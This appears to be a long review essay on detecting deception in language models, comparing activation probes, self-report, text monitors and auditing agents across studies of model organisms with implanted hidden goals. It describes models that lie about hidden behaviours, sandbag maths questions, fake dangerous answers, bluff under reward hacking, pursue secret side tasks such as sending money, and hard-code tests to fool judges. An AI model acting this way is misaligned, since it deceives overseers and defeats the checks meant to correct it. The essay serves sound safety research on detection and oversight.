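| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught at 2% FPR, probe | Lies caught at 2% FPR, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 100% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
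| Deflects requests that harm animals | 94% | 92% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 85% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 91% | 86% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over rival models | 90% | 91% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 83% | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 81% | 97% | 48% | 74% |
| Fails English maths questions on purpose | 63% | 72% | 5% | 6% |
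| Median | 91% | 91% | 40% | 39% |

Self-report uses output probabilities and no activations, so it counts as behavioural evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe introspective falsehoods as impossible to detect from visible outputs alone. This is true for someone who sees only the denial, but too strong if they can also ask a follow-up question and see how probable each reply was. The results show that a lie usually leaves a trace beyond its wording, and in these model organisms the trace often appears in the output probabilities as well as the activations. At a 2% false positive rate, both methods missed a median of about 60% of the lies.

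The probe did worst on the model that fails maths questions on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not have believed it had the hidden behaviour while it was being questioned. When they put an example of the behaviour in the previous turn, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. They also tested an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it too did worst on this model. The explanation is reasonable, but if researchers can attribute a detector's misses to missing beliefs, it becomes hard for any experiment to show that the detector has failed.

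### Falsehoods without an implanted goal

Two further tests did not depend on a goal that researchers had trained into the model. In the first, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They then added a note that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. In one example, Qwen3.5-397B always chose option C on a question about the Stone Age. When told that the key marked D, it argued for D without mentioning the key. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "Yes" as the model's reply. That reply is a lie if the key changed the model's answer, but true if the key agreed with it.

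The axial probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies on all but the two weakest models, with false positive rates of at most 7%. On the two weakest, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest replies. Self-report was again nearly perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. A well-informed reader might also guess some of these cases from the text, since a model that argues for a wrong option has probably followed the key.

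The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. The falsehoods in these answers came from the developers' own training, which makes them more realistic than those of any of the organisms. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest, while self-report ranged from 70% to 96% on the Qwen models. This is the study's clearest case of probes on activations outperforming the model's own probabilities.

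However, a Claude model produced the labels by reading the answers, so a judge without the same censorship could detect these falsehoods in the text. The probe would be most useful to someone whose only available judges were censored in the same way. The test also excluded all answers that the judge found partly misleading, which made up between 81% and 92% of each model's answers.

### The earlier negative result

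A few months earlier, Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They built 13 organisms, using one or two base models for each of the seven hidden behaviours above, and compared lies that came from training with lies that came from instructions in a prompt. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

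| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe from earlier work | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Classifier on yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

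The linear probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 75%. It tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known earlier experiment with this kind of probe, they also found an error in calibrating the threshold. Correcting it cut the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

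Better probes explain part of the difference between the two studies. On the same seven behaviours, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 94% for the axial probe, against 75% for the best probe in the earlier work. Replacing the axial probe with a linear probe at the best single layer closes about half of that gap. The rest comes from some mixture of differences in training data, questions and choice of honest answers, and nobody has separated their effects. For this comparison, the axial probe also had the model's written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, in its context. That seems to have helped only a little. The median for the same seven behaviours is still about 90% in the earlier table, where the researchers had removed the reasoning and used different honest answers.

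Cooney and colleagues also doubt that many older organisms were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it automatically, without any underlying belief. In seven existing families of organisms, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In one test, they asked for French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An older organism, trained to believe that the user was a woman, still assumed a man in 23% of test cases. Their own gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other.

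Requiring proof that a model believes the opposite of what it says limits the tests to lies that some method can already expose. Both studies took their goal-denial lies from cases where the chain of thought revealed the goal. Neither includes a model trained to lie that keeps its goal out of both its reasoning and its answers, although developers would most need a probe for this kind of model.

### Catching agents in the act

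Hollinsworth and colleagues also used their probes to monitor AI agents. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated office and computing jobs, an agent works on a user's task. In some runs, its system prompt also tells it to do a secret side task, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account. After each step, the researchers applied their lie detector with a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They counted every step from the agent's first action on the side task onward as bad.

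| | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The text monitors were action-only, so they could not read the agent's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this restriction because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable in future models. The probes therefore beat the best action-only monitors, but the comparison does not show how they would perform against a monitor that also reads the chain of thought. The text monitors did not see the system prompt either, whereas the agent's activations came from a context that contained the secret instruction. The probes did more than detect the instruction, though. On Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, about a third of the steps that counted as harmless came from agents that had the instruction but had not yet acted on it, so a probe that detected only the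 instruction would have wrongly flagged those steps.

The differences in AUROC are small, but the practical difference is larger. At a 1% false positive rate, the EFC probe's detection rate for bad steps by Qwen3.5-397B was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the main text monitor's. The probe also cost far less to run. However, that agent's honest BashArena runs averaged 78 steps, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce roughly one false alarm per run.

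This experiment is evidence that probes work well as monitors and take little compute. It is weaker evidence that they detect what a transcript cannot show, because the actions were in the transcript. A language model that had been told about the side task labelled the steps from the visible text.

### Answers that only sound dangerous

Safety testers often try to trick a model into giving harmful instructions and have another model judge whether the trick worked. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models respond with instructions that sound dangerous but are useless. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, explained how to make "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists.

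Given an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, many models chose to fake, for no reason the researchers could identify. The researchers then instructed more than 80 models to produce fakes. These fooled all eight output judges tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Judges that are fooled overestimate how dangerous a model is. This is less harmful than underestimating the danger, but it still spoils the test, because a score no longer shows whether the model gave real help.

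To detect the fakes, the researchers trained linear probes on examples where a model presented the same fact honestly or dishonestly. On three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the fakes and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests. The fakes differed from the ordinary answers in their dangerous subject matter as well as their dishonesty, so Panfilov and colleagues also used school maths problems reworded to involve harmful topics. They picked problems that each model could solve when they were worded harmlessly, then told the model to answer harmful questions with deliberate errors. A wrong answer was therefore very probably intentional, and a right one meant the model had ignored the instruction.

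The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 96% on QwQ-32B and 73% on Qwen3-32B, but only 8% on Qwen3-4B. Adding the probe's direction to QwQ-32B's activations, or subtracting it, moved the rate of deliberate errors between 5% and 96%. The direction therefore affects whether the model lies, rather than merely correlating with lying.

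But GPT-5, reading the chain of thought and the answer, scored 96% and 74% on the same two larger models. The probe detected much more than a judge that read only the answers, and about as much as a good judge that also read the reasoning. The probes gave no useful signal on models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing. That result is worrying for developers who hope to rely on activations when the chain of thought becomes unreliable.

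### A probe that outlasts the honest answer

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to give false answers without being told to. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on logic puzzles in which the model must say whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. For example, if the facts are p1 and p2, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, and another derives p4 from p3, then the goal p4 follows. If the second rule needs p6 instead of p3, p4 does not follow.

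The reward paid an amount b for answering "derivable" without a proof, whether or not this was correct. It paid r for answering "underivable" with a full list of what does follow, provided that a checker accepted the list. This imitates a common problem with code, where a test can confirm that a program is faulty but can't confirm that it is correct. For a puzzle with no solution, the comparison is

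bluff: b for certain

honest attempt: p × r on average

where p is the chance that the list passes the check. At the start of one set of runs, p was 0.77. If r is 1.04 times b, an honest attempt is worth 0.77 × 1.04 = 0.80 times b, so the bluff pays better. Runs at that ratio collapsed, and the model answered "derivable" to almost everything.

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe on activations to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten collapsed models, whose answers had become nearly uniform. It still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 92% and 99%.

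The probe's original cutoff, however, labelled between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Training had moved their scores past the cutoff, but the two groups' scores remained separate. An auditor who relied on the old cutoff would conclude that the model had come to believe its own answers. As with the linear probe on trained liars, the ranking remained more reliable than the cutoff after training, and resetting the cutoff requires some cases with known answers. The shift also raises the possibility that the probe partly measures the answer the model is about to give, as well as the truth about the puzzle.

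### Interrogations and audits

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a demonstration in which FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. The model denied having a hidden goal even when the questioner threatened it with destruction, but confessed when it received a password. The example shows that questioning a model can fail to reveal a hidden goal, but it is not evidence that interpretability can reveal one, because FAR.AI reported no probe results for these denials. Anyone who read enough of the physics answers could also have noticed the behaviour.

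Two more of FAR.AI's models mislead the judge itself. One accurately rates the safety of other models' answers but approves its own instructions for biological attacks. The other, a coding model, writes a program to pass a single test and adds a long justification. A small judge accepted this program despite an explicit warning about the trick. A linear probe has no goals that a model could appeal to and can't collude with the model, but it can still be wrong.

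In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and others try to find it. FAR.AI reports that in Anthropic's game, the team with only black-box access failed to find the hidden misbehaviour. In a separate exercise by FAR.AI, testers with only black-box methods could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming. Both failures support giving auditors wider access, but they don't show that the auditors failed because they lacked interpretability tools. Wider access may also let an auditor retrain the model or search its training data, and in other audits internal tools gave no advantage.

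### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Most of these experiments depend on flaws that researchers implanted, often by training on a few thousand examples with a single theme. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that this kind of training can make a model unusually easy to interpret. They ran the same random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it decoded to words such as "culinary". When they added it to the model's activations, the model wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated prompts.

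They then asked an AI agent to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them when it had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, but for only 39% when it had 50 questions and no internal information. Minder and colleagues see this result as a reason for caution about white-box methods, because the trace appears to be a form of overfitting. Since every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. Broad training, of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace.

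Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. When ordinary text made up half of the data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The extra text sometimes also weakened the false belief the researchers wanted to implant, so a realistic model organism can be harder to make.

It isn't clear how far this problem affects lie detectors. Minder and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version to find a topic, whereas the FIBS probes were trained on unrelated conversations to detect falsehood. A constantly active goal would still be easier for a probe to find when the model denies it. However, Cooney and colleagues found trained lies harder to detect than prompted ones, so implanted flaws do not always make detectors look better than they are. The politically motivated falsehoods are the best evidence against the objection, because they came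 from commercial developers' training rather than a researcher's narrow dataset. The collapsed logic models also learned to bluff without any examples of lying, but their training was just as narrow.

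## Why interpretability cannot replace behavioural evidence

The best probes can separate a lie about a hidden goal from an honest denial in the same words, but this does not show that developers could judge models by their internals alone. According to one common argument, only interpretability can show that a model is safe, because a capable deceptive model can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing.

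Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted the argument for relying on interpretability instead of behavioural tests, but argued against it in 2025. He agrees that behavioural tests are weak, but objects that supporters of the argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Researchers need behavioural evidence to label the examples they use to train a probe, and the probe can learn the wrong property even if the labels are correct. Failing to detect a problem is only weak evidence that there isn't one, and a detection may not persuade the people who have to act on it.

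### Labels that come from behaviour

A probe's training labels have to come from somewhere other than the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on transcripts in which a careful reader could see the contradiction. Cooney and colleagues used the models' written reasoning to confirm the lies they had trained the models to tell.

Systematic labelling mistakes do more damage than random ones. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the probe cannot predict which ones, so with enough examples it learns the true pattern and may become more accurate than its labels. But if the wrong 10% are all programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, a probe can learn to predict the engineer's verdict, just as the code checker could.

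Researchers can also misname a sparse autoencoder feature, since they name it from the passages that activate it. If those passages are all honest and all sound honest, both "honesty" and "sounding honest" fit as names. Researchers can check a name by raising or lowering the feature's activation and watching how the model's answers change, but that check relies on behavioural evidence.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers have no trustworthy labels for strategic deception, the most dangerous kind, in which a system acts in order to create a false belief. A poker player who bluffs does this. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

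A single transcript rarely shows whether a model is deliberately deceiving its overseers or following a learned habit. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a model learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it picked up a habit of tone. To find out, researchers have to change the model's circumstances and see how its behaviour responds. Instructing a model to deceive doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may treat the instruction as role-play, or the prompt may change what it believes.

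The best reply is that a detector can learn from easy cases and still work on hard ones. The FIBS probes, trained on visible contradictions, detected lies about hidden goals. Smith and colleagues accept that such generalisation has often worked in machine learning. Hollinsworth and colleagues also avoid the question of what the model intends by looking for knowing falsehoods. But checking that the detector has generalised still requires some hard cases with reliable labels. Written reasoning can supply these for current models, though Smith and colleagues doubt that it will always be enough.

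### A probe that confuses truth with the expected answer

Even perfect labels can fit two different properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
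|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies. In those rows the secret bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe for the expected answer would have exactly the same weights. In the rival rows they are opposites, which gives

AUROC for the expected answer = 100% − AUROC for the secret bit

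Jayabahu calls this complete overlap between the training labels "perfect aliasing". Each prompt also set a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, to stop a probe from simply reading the letter the model was about to write.

Jayabahu then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, the probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.6% for the secret bit on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. It ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The same probe scored 99.4% as a detector of the expected answer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 100% for the secret bit on the same activations. An auditor with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth, although a linear probe could still recover it perfectly.

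The comparison is slightly uneven because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from rivals. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of the prompt rather than a belief. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted on both kinds of user still reached 100% in the later layers of one Gemma model, but no model in that version lied reliably.

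Aliasing can lead to inversion but does not always do so. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, and their probes, which were fitted on allies, scored 81.5% and 96.9%.

Testing the probe on more allies would not reveal the problem. In a separate experiment, Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, wording the instruction in several different ways. For one wording, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on ally conversations with that wording to a probe carried over from another wording. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations, the newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 8.0% and the carried-over probe had one of 98.6%.

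Researchers can reduce this risk by training on cases where the two properties differ, such as the "Yes" and "No" replies in the FIBS data. But this requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have never caught deceiving anyone. The method also separates only the properties that someone has thought of.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu took the direction found by the more accurate Gemma probe and added it to the activations of the model that always lied to rivals. At every strength tested, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. The model might still use that information in some way this intervention failed to change, so the test isn't conclusive.

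### What a silent detector shows

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model is lying about a hidden goal. Their detector catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers, which is about the median performance of the best probe on the eight model organisms described earlier. If it flags the model's denial, the chance that the model is lying becomes

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 69%

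If it doesn't, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 6.4%

A flag changes the auditors' estimate a great deal, but the absence of one lowers it by less than four percentage points. More negative results would help if the detector's misses were independent, but a probe that can't detect how this model encodes its goal will probably miss it every time.

Nanda expects such misses for several reasons. Superposition can spread a feature over many neurons, and sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules that no neat explanation covers. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the part that neat explanations do cover, but isn't sure. Researchers have no complete account of any large model to check their tools against, so they can't say whether ruling out deception would require understanding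 90% of a network or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that a particular tool can't interpret.

One possible answer is to build a new system from only the parts that researchers understand. This might work in principle, but current methods explain far too little of a large model. The exact values of the new system's features could also encode behaviour that researchers have not explained.

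Behavioural tests have the same weakness as interpretability, since a model can pass every test and still have a trigger that nobody tried. Nanda agrees, and concludes that neither approach is likely to give highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Nanda assumes no major breakthrough, and is reluctant to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

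Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, since even an imperfect method is useful if it sometimes catches what the others miss. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests, for example by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. When a model does something strange, researchers may get a possible explanation from interpretability that they can check in other ways.

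This view favours simple tools. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Nanda describes becoming "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains why the DeepMind team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to work it can test on current ones. One influence was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises tests, in which steering activations, a simple method, worked better than more complex ones.

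### Evidence that other people can check

A correct finding from a model's internals may not change a decision. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines that a well-supported method for reading a model's predictions indicates that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. If people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation, Greenblatt doubts that they would withdraw the model or make other large sacrifices. Greenblatt expects the same reaction to a deception probe that fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

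Greenblatt thinks evidence strong enough to cause drastic action must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. This argument is about persuasion, so it would hold even if the method were right. Internal evidence can help find such behaviour, for instance by leading researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. The researchers would then have to show that the same amount of searching wouldn't make any model look bad. Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of behaviour people have already seen, such as an attempt to sabotage safety research.

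Some useful responses don't require everyone to trust the detector. Staff who do trust it could tighten the controls on a suspect model, or use the detector to study ways of removing the problem. A company could also commit in advance to act on a detector's result, perhaps in a legally binding contract. This is the best reply to Greenblatt's worry, because people would argue about the detector's reliability before they had a valuable model to lose. But few companies would commit without first seeing the detector work on known cases that had already been labelled.

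### Auditing agents with and without internal access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much interpretability tools help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four with each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

The four versions come from two choices in training. The researchers taught the behaviour either with chats that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate discreet answers or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Before this second stage, chat-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut these rates to about 1%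 and 2%.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was correct. The researchers ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts:

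| Black-box tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the target continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |

There were five white-box tools. Two steered activations, one of them towards honesty. The others were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

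| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Chats | Milder | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Chats | Stronger | −3.8 |

The four groups are equal in size, so the average change across the benchmark is close to zero. Much of this is due to honesty steering, which made models admit to faults they didn't have and cut the success rate to 22.3%. The published averages imply that the other four tools together raised success by about three points, far less than the best prompting tools did.

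Interpretability did worse here than the experimental design would lead us to expect. The researchers trained the models to withstand revealing prompts but not to hide anything from internal tools, so white-box methods should have had the advantage. However, text completion also had an advantage that it might not have on a naturally misaligned model, because document-trained models tended to reproduce their training text. It succeeded on 86.6% of the document-trained models that had milder training against confession. On chat-trained models with stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

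Some models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped to find this behaviour. This is consistent with the earlier argument about dormant rules, because the autoencoders, oracles and logit lens read activations from 50 generic prompts, on which the rule was probably inactive. User sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

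The agent also failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheats at programming by hard-coding the answers to tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable agent might have done better, so AuditBench measures the agent as well as the tools. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another study in which activation oracles gave such agents no clear benefit.

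AuditBench's results are consistent with the successful detection of hidden goals described earlier, because its tools did not include a lie-detecting probe. A lie detector classifies whether a particular denial is false, whereas the agent had to work out what the model was hiding.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when interpretability tools add to what a model says about itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Under one illustrative rule, a model violates a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

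When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or missing, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The unsuccessful methods, like Jayabahu's probe, measured a proxy. Zhong and colleagues found that they mostly reflected what was in the prompt rather than which parts of it determined the decision.

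Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of internal tools:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in natural-log units, that the tool adds about the model's next decision when the agent already has the transcript and the model's explanation. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no internal tool can help.

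Other audits fit this pattern. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that black-box auditors do better on models whose written reasoning mentions the implanted bias more often (correlation 0.79). However, these comparisons all use implanted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that their results may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

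Access to a model's weights can also help auditors get better text from it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, add weights to a model so that it describes what it learned in training. They first train 682 copies of one model, each to have a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. The copies fall into eight categories, but the main adapter used only six.

The adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits any copy. The researchers train one adapter across all the copies, asking each copy about its unusual behaviours and minimising

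−log P(correct description of copy i's behaviour | question, copy i with the adapter)

The copies have different behaviours, so the adapter can't succeed by learning a single description. In a second stage, the researchers collect reports from copies they had set aside, have a judge score them, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.

Shenoy and colleagues report that AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of audits with this tool, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The latest AuditBench figure for text completion is 58.0%, so this tool's lead over good prompting may be very small.

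The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The method identified the harmful compliance at least once for seven of them, although its reports never mentioned the cipher. A harder case was a model with 52 strange behaviours that all served one hidden aim, getting a high score from a reward model. The reports covered 16 of the behaviours but never the aim. An auditor would most want to know the aim, because it could help predict behaviours nobody has seen.

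Much of the knowledge seems to have been available already, since adding a single learned vector at one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent in one test. The main weakness is that, on models without the behaviours in question, the adapter often falsely reports behaviours from its own training set. An auditor therefore has to check each report by testing what the model does, which also produces the kind of evidence Greenblatt thinks people will accept.

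### Problems that ordinary training can fix

Marks, who worked on AuditBench and introspection adapters, has proposed a rule of thumb for when interpretability is worth using. If a problem is easy to provoke and recognise in a model's behaviour, the best ordinary training methods will probably fix it at least as well as interpretability would, because they need only inputs that bring out the problem and an overseer who can spot it. Flattery usually meets both conditions, so Marks sees little reason to control it by steering activations.

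For example, SHIFT repaired the classifier that confused profession with gender, but ordinary training on balanced data worked equally well. SHIFT's only advantage was that it did not need that data.

Marks expects interpretability to help when one of the two conditions fails. The overseer may be unable to recognise the problem, as when a coding model represents internally that it is cheating but reviewers can't follow how. Or the right inputs may be unavailable. For example, if all the chest X-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients. Even then, Marks advises developers to look for better data or better oversight first, since these are often simpler.

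Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish flattery from strategic deception. Developers can measure flattery and train against it, but a strategically deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

Marks's rule does not apply to probes used only as classifiers, because Marks reserves the word "interpretability" for methods that depend on a person understanding the model's computation. A probe for a visible problem can still be worth running if it costs much less than having another language model read every answer.

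## How two imperfect signals combine

A probe that misses many lies can still be worth adding to a text judge if it catches some of the lies the judge misses. Two signals are complementary to the extent that each is right where the other is wrong, which their separate accuracies don't show. Two detectors that each catch 80% of lies could together catch anywhere from 80%, if they miss the same lies, to 100%, if they miss entirely different ones.

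### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 10,000 responses, 100 deceptive and 9,900 honest. A text judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 60% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2% catches 60 deceptive responses and raises 198 false alarms. A probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 3% catches 80 and raises 297 false alarms.

Suppose the two detectors' errors are independent, so that the judge is as likely to catch a lie the probe misses as any other lie. The judge then catches 60% of the 20 lies the probe misses, or 12. A system that flags a response when either detector does catches 80 + 12 = 92 lies. It raises about 198 + 297 - 6 = 489 false alarms, subtracting 6 because both detectors flag about 6 of the same honest responses. A system that requires both flags catches 60% of the probe's 80 lies, or 48, with about 6 false alarms.

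Now suppose the probe catches every lie that the judge catches. Flagging on either signal then finds no more lies than the probe alone, and the judge adds about 192 false alarms.

| Rule | False alarms | Lies caught, independent errors | Lies caught, if the probe catches all the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 198 | 60 | 60 |
| Probe alone | 297 | 80 | 80 |
| Flag if either does | 489 | 92 | 80 |
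| Flag only if both do | 6 | 48 | 60 |

The false alarms are independent in both cases. The number of lies caught by at least one detector plus the number caught by both is always 140, so with more overlap, a system that flags on either signal catches fewer lies and one that requires both catches more. A developer who sends flagged responses to human reviewers might accept 489 false alarms to find 92 lies, while one who blocks responses automatically would probably want to require both signals, which gives 6 false alarms.

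Even if the errors are independent, the developer could drop the judge and lower the probe's threshold until the probe alone raised 489 false alarms, an FPR of 4.9%. Flagging on either signal is better only if the probe alone would catch fewer than 92 lies at that threshold.

### Choosing the second signal

When a system flags on either signal, a candidate detector is useful to the extent that it catches lies the current detector misses. If a probe catches 80 of 100 lies, adding a judge that catches only 30 of the 100, but 15 of the 20 the probe misses, would raise the total to 95, which is higher than the total with the 60% judge.

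Two signals can have low correlation and still gain little from being combined. A detector that flags responses at random is uncorrelated with every probe, and nearly everything it adds is a false alarm. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 24 text monitors and found that the correlation between two monitors' scores barely predicted how much the pair improved on its better member.

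When a system requires both flags, the arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds of a lie after both flags = odds before × (probe's TPR / FPR) × (judge's TPR / FPR)

In the example, the odds are 1/99 × 26.7 × 30 = 8.1, so about 89% of the responses that both signals flag are lies. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for security holes, applies the same formula to a two-stage check, with an example in which the second stage raises the share of correct findings from 14% to 57%. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If the second stage always gives the same result as the first, its ratio is 1 and it adds no information.

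The paper recommends a second stage that comes from a different model provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or is a fixed rule that the first-stage model can't fake. Jha's results cast doubt on changing provider, because pairs of monitors from different model families worked no better than pairs from the same family once the monitors were matched for skill. But all of these monitors read text, so the results do not show whether a monitor that reads activations would help.

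Adding more language-model judges may help less over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement that comes from high accuracy alone. A probe offers different evidence, but it can only detect what the monitored model represents.

Measuring whether a probe complements the current detector requires labelled lies that the detector misses. If people label the lies by reading transcripts, the test set will contain only lies that can be recognised from the text, and the probe will have little chance to show an advantage.

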